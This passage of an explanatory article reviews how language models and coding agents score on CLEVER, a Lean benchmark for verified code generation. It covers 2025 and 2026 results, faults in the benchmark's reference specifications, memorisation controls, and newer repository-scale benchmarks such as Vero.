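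Provers have improved since then. Feng and colleagues used one called Aristotle to compare their generated specifications with VERINA's references, and proved them equivalent for 150 of 188 tasks. This weakens the practical case for relying on tests.

CLEVER's method has an advantage over tests and AI judges because an equivalence proof covers every input and Lean checks each step. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification whose precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, yet in its tests it accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one. An attempt to prove it equivalent to a correct specification would have failed. CLEVER's strictness also helped expose its own errors, since agents found most of them while trying to work out why two specifications differed.

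Sosso and colleagues suggest settling what a task means before scoring it. Benchmark authors could write more precise descriptions, or have an AI judge look for other readings until only one remains. For problem 30, adding "in any order" to the English description would be enough to settle the meaning. When a proof isn't feasible, they recommend combining AI judges with property-based tests, and having the model verify a program against its own specification, which can reveal contradictions.

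Nair and colleagues also favour combining several measures, but their results show that each can introduce its own errors. Their test software recorded 469 failures on VERINA's tasks, and in 357 of these the software itself reported an error.

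## How well do models perform on CLEVER?

In 2025, no model solved more than one of CLEVER's 161 tasks end to end. The best result in the 2026 audit under the same scoring rule was 59 tasks, by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The same agent succeeded on 151 of 157 tasks by a looser measure that doesn't depend on the reference specifications.

### One solved task in 2025

Thakur and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote all four parts of a solution after seeing one or two worked examples (few-shot prompting). For GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, they also tried leaving the two proofs to the proof-search agent COPRA.

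| Configuration | Specifications that compiled | Specifications certified | Programs that compiled | Programs certified | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 84% | 1 | 68% | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini, few-shot | 83% | 2 | 83% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7, few-shot | 87% | 1 | 65% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 71% | 1 | 61% | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 76% | 3 | 68% | 6 | 1 |
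| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 81% | 2 | 65% | 14 | 1 |

Problem 53 was the only task that any model solved. Most outputs compiled, but the models could rarely prove anything about what they had written. For example, o4-mini wrote 134 programs that compiled and passed their tests, but it proved only three of them correct.

The joint score seems to be low because models certified so few specifications. No configuration certified more than three, so none could have solved more than three tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and few-shot Claude 3.7 each certified only one specification, for problem 53, and went on to solve that task. Thakur and colleagues give a more complicated explanation, which is that the tasks with manageable equivalence proofs tended to have hard correctness proofs, and vice versa.

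Equivalence proofs were harder to find than correctness proofs. They averaged 16 to 38 lines, depending on the configuration, while correctness proofs averaged 6 to 14. When Claude 3.7 with COPRA found an equivalence proof, it took on average about five of the ten minutes allowed for the whole task. Errors in the references also made many equivalence proofs impossible.

Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, the official ranking, still had a top score of 1 of 161 problems in May 2026. It had gained two entries since the paper. GPT-OSS 20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, solved problem 53 with COPRA. GPT-5 mini, with a specialised model called Kimina Prover writing the proofs, solved no problems end to end. Developers have to submit their own results, so the ranking can be out of date.

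### Three coding agents in 2026

The agents that Sosso and colleagues used for their audit did far better. The table gives their results and the number of tasks each row covers. A specification counts as accepted if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference. To count as valid, it only has to be a reading of the English that the agent judged admissible.

| What the agent achieved | Tasks counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
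|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted specification | all 161 | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Program proved correct against the reference | all 161 | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Both of these (CLEVER's end-to-end score) | all 161 | 55 (34.2%) | 56 (34.8%) | 35 (21.7%) |
| Program proved correct against the reference | 78 sound tasks | 70 (89.7%) | 72 (92.3%) | 53 (67.9%) |
| Valid specification, and program proved correct against it | 157 feasible tasks | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

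The agents wrote specifications under two prompts, and a task counts as solved if either prompt led to success. An extra run with up to four specifications per task raised Claude's end-to-end score from 55 to 59.

Writing proofs was no longer the main obstacle. Claude failed or ran out of time in 27 of 805 proof attempts, GPT-5.4 in 59 and Kimi in 170. In the rest, the agent either finished the proof or argued that the statement was flawed.

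Claude proved its programs correct against its own specifications on 154 tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so on 155. Claude leads in the last row because more of its specifications counted as valid.

### How one agent can score both 37% and 96%

Claude succeeded end to end on 59 of the 161 tasks, or 37%. All 59 are among the 78 tasks that have a sound reference and that a model can complete, so its score on those tasks is 76%. On nine more of the 78, Claude proved a program correct and wrote a valid specification but never matched that specification to the reference. Adding these gives 68 of 78, or 87%.

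The last step lets Claude prove its program against its own specification. Errors in the references then no longer matter, and only the four tasks with defects in other fixed parts of the file are excluded. Claude succeeded on 151 of the remaining 157, or 96%. Roughly two thirds of the increase from 37% to 96% therefore comes from excluding faulty or impossible tasks.

Better instructions did little to close the gap between valid and accepted specifications. Claude reviewed its first run and drafted advice on matters such as edge cases. Sosso and colleagues edited this advice and gave it to all three agents. Claude's valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but its accepted specifications fell from 59 to 56. In its extra run, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications for 105 tasks, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

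The 96% figure also has a weakness, because it drops CLEVER's independent check on the specification. A specification counted as valid if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference, judged both readings defensible, or judged only the reference to be wrong, so each model was in effect assessing its own specifications. GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a sound reference to be wrong, and this mistake can make a bad specification count as valid.

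Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable, so its figure is the best supported of the three. CLEVER's developers reviewed the findings about their own references but not the agents' specifications. The correctness proofs add some protection because no program can meet a contradictory specification, but a specification that is too weak can still pass. Attempts at these proofs exposed a few faults that the comparison with the reference had missed.

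### Lean tools and more time

After 2025, both the models and the way they were run changed. Sosso and colleagues ran theirs as coding agents, which could edit a file, compile it, read the errors and try again. One add-on connected the agents to Lean's language server, the program that reports errors and unproved goals to an editor. It also let them search Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Another add-on supplied advice on tactics and a command that starts repeated rounds of proving.

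A comparison using the same model suggests that this mattered a great deal. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to write complete correctness proofs for CLEVER in a single pass, with 128 tries per task. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, proved 23.6%, so Claude proved at most that share. With Lean tools, the same Claude model proved programs correct on 65% of the tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the models in the single-pass test had to verify programs written by GPT-5.2, while the agent could choose a program that was easy to verify.

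An earlier trial by Sosso and colleagues supports this. It used 32 sound tasks that already had a program and needed only a proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 31 of the proofs using Lean tools and the older Opus 4.5 model. Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write whole proofs, found 7 without feedback from Lean.

The agents also had more time per attempt. Claude and GPT-5.4 had one hour, and Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster, had four. The median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes for Claude, 5.6 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Kimi, and writing a specification or program took about a minute and a half. Claude's medians for the four steps add up to about 16 minutes, so the old ten-minute limit would probably have cut off many of its successes.

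The setups also differed in smaller ways. Under the second prompt, the agents saw the example tests while writing their specifications, which the original protocol didn't allow. Sosso and colleagues also corrected typing errors and faulty tests in the benchmark but left the reference specifications alone. They know of no system that has solved more than 1 of the 161 problems under the original time limit, so the rise from 1 to 59 can't be credited to better models alone.

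Costs are known only for Claude. The median attempt cost $0.25 for a specification or program and $1.17 for a proof. A few slow attempts raised the average for a proof to $2.26, and those that ran for the full hour cost about $11 each. At the average price, the two proofs for one task cost about $4.50.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

CLEVER's repository has been public since February 2025, before any of the three models in the audit was released. Their training data may include it, along with Python solutions to the original HumanEval exercises. Sosso and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on 16 tasks as a control. OpenAI gives that model's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, before the repository was public, so the run gives some idea of how much any exposure to the repository mattered.

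GPT-5.1 completed 31 of 80 proof attempts, and GPT-5.4 completed 52 of the same 80. On the looser end-to-end measure, with each model using its own valid specifications, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 11 of the 16 tasks and GPT-5.4 on 15. GPT-5.1 therefore solved most of the sample even though it had probably never seen CLEVER. GPT-5.4's lead may come from greater ability, exposure to the benchmark or both, and 16 tasks are too few to say much about the size of any effect.

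To keep their own solutions out of future training data, Sosso and colleagues published only digital fingerprints of them. Other researchers can request the full files and check them against the fingerprints.

### Partial results

Most other groups have used CLEVER to test one part of the process. Li and colleagues tested only correctness proofs. Their system, Goedel-Code-Prover, uses a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It works in two stages:

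1. It splits the theorem into simpler lemmas, always starting with the most complex statement left. Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the original statement, and random testing throws out any split that contains a lemma with a counterexample.
2. It tries to prove each remaining lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise failed proofs.

The system proved 54.0% of CLEVER's correctness theorems, for programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked. This is more than twice the best single-pass result, but the system used a different and more extensive search, and Li and colleagues did not match the computing budgets. Random testing disproved another 10 of the theorems. The system's longest CLEVER proof was 559 lines long.

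Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* for EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system that uses Anthropic's Fable-5 model. EasyProver can hand parts of a proof to dozens of sub-agents, each with its own copy of the project. It settled 113 (79.0%) of the 143 CLEVER tasks that could be translated to its version of Lean.

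EasyProver's result on CLEVER isn't directly comparable with Goedel-Code-Prover's 54.0%, because it counts disproofs as well as proofs. If Goedel-Code-Prover's 10 disproofs counted too, it would have settled about 60% of the 161 tasks. EasyProver did much better on three other code-verification benchmarks, settling at least 99.5% of the tasks. Faulty references can't fully explain its lower result on CLEVER, since disproving a false theorem would have counted as a success.

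Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, changed the tasks by translating CLEVER's specifications for use with imperative programs, which use loops and variables that change as the program runs. Their agent has to supply loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. An automatic solver then proves the routine parts, and the agent proves the rest in Lean.

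The best configuration solved 62% of the translated tasks, but Gloeckle and colleagues caution that the result isn't directly comparable with scores on CLEVER. Their safeguard against copying also differs from CLEVER's. Their specifications may spell out the computation, but a language model checks that the solution is written in an imperative style, so an agent can't paste in the specification as its program.

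The 2025 vericoding benchmark, which covers Lean and two other verification languages, also gives models the specification, so its results don't measure the ability that CLEVER's first stage tests.

Nair and colleagues tested the first stage by having GPT-5.6 write specifications for all 161 tasks. Lean's type checker accepted 145 (90.1%) with CLEVER's own few-shot prompts and 138 with a plain prompt and no retries. These rates are close to the 87% that Claude 3.7 reached in 2025, whereas the audit's agents, which could compile and fix their work, produced specifications that compiled for every task.

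By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an end-to-end CLEVER score for a model newer than the three in the audit. The results for Fable-5 and GPT-5.6 each cover only part of the process.

### From single functions to whole repositories

As systems get close to the maximum score on single-function problems, researchers have started to build harder tests. Ganguly and colleagues translated Rust programs into Lean, where proofs must also account for issues such as integer overflow and array bounds. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements about these programs, with half an hour for each.

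Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) test agents on whole repositories in *Vero*. Several of them had also worked on VERINA, the rival benchmark of single functions. Vero has 43 projects based on real software, including smart contracts, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries. Each project spans several Lean files, and the projects together contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Vero supplies the specifications, so it doesn't test whether an agent can write them. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification in it within 90 minutes.

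GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and GPT-5.5 at its default setting and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2 each. When the agents received finished programs and only had to write the proofs, GPT-5.5 solved 25 at its highest setting, Opus 4.8 solved 10, GPT-5.5 at its default setting solved 6, and Sonnet 5 solved 2. Ten projects went unsolved in both versions of the test.

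Having agents write the program themselves helped in some cases and hurt in others. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications, and then proved all of them. In 17 others, an agent solved a project when given the program but failed when it also had to write it.

GPT-5.5's best configuration proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, so its failures were concentrated in a minority of hard ones. It left 16 projects unfinished, 9 of them with more than ten specifications unproved. These specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants, which are facts that hold throughout a program's operation and can be shared by many proofs. Almost all of the successful runs built a library of lemmas and used them in several proofs. The two Claude models were often still writing proofs when the 90-minute limit ran out,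 so a longer limit might raise their scores.
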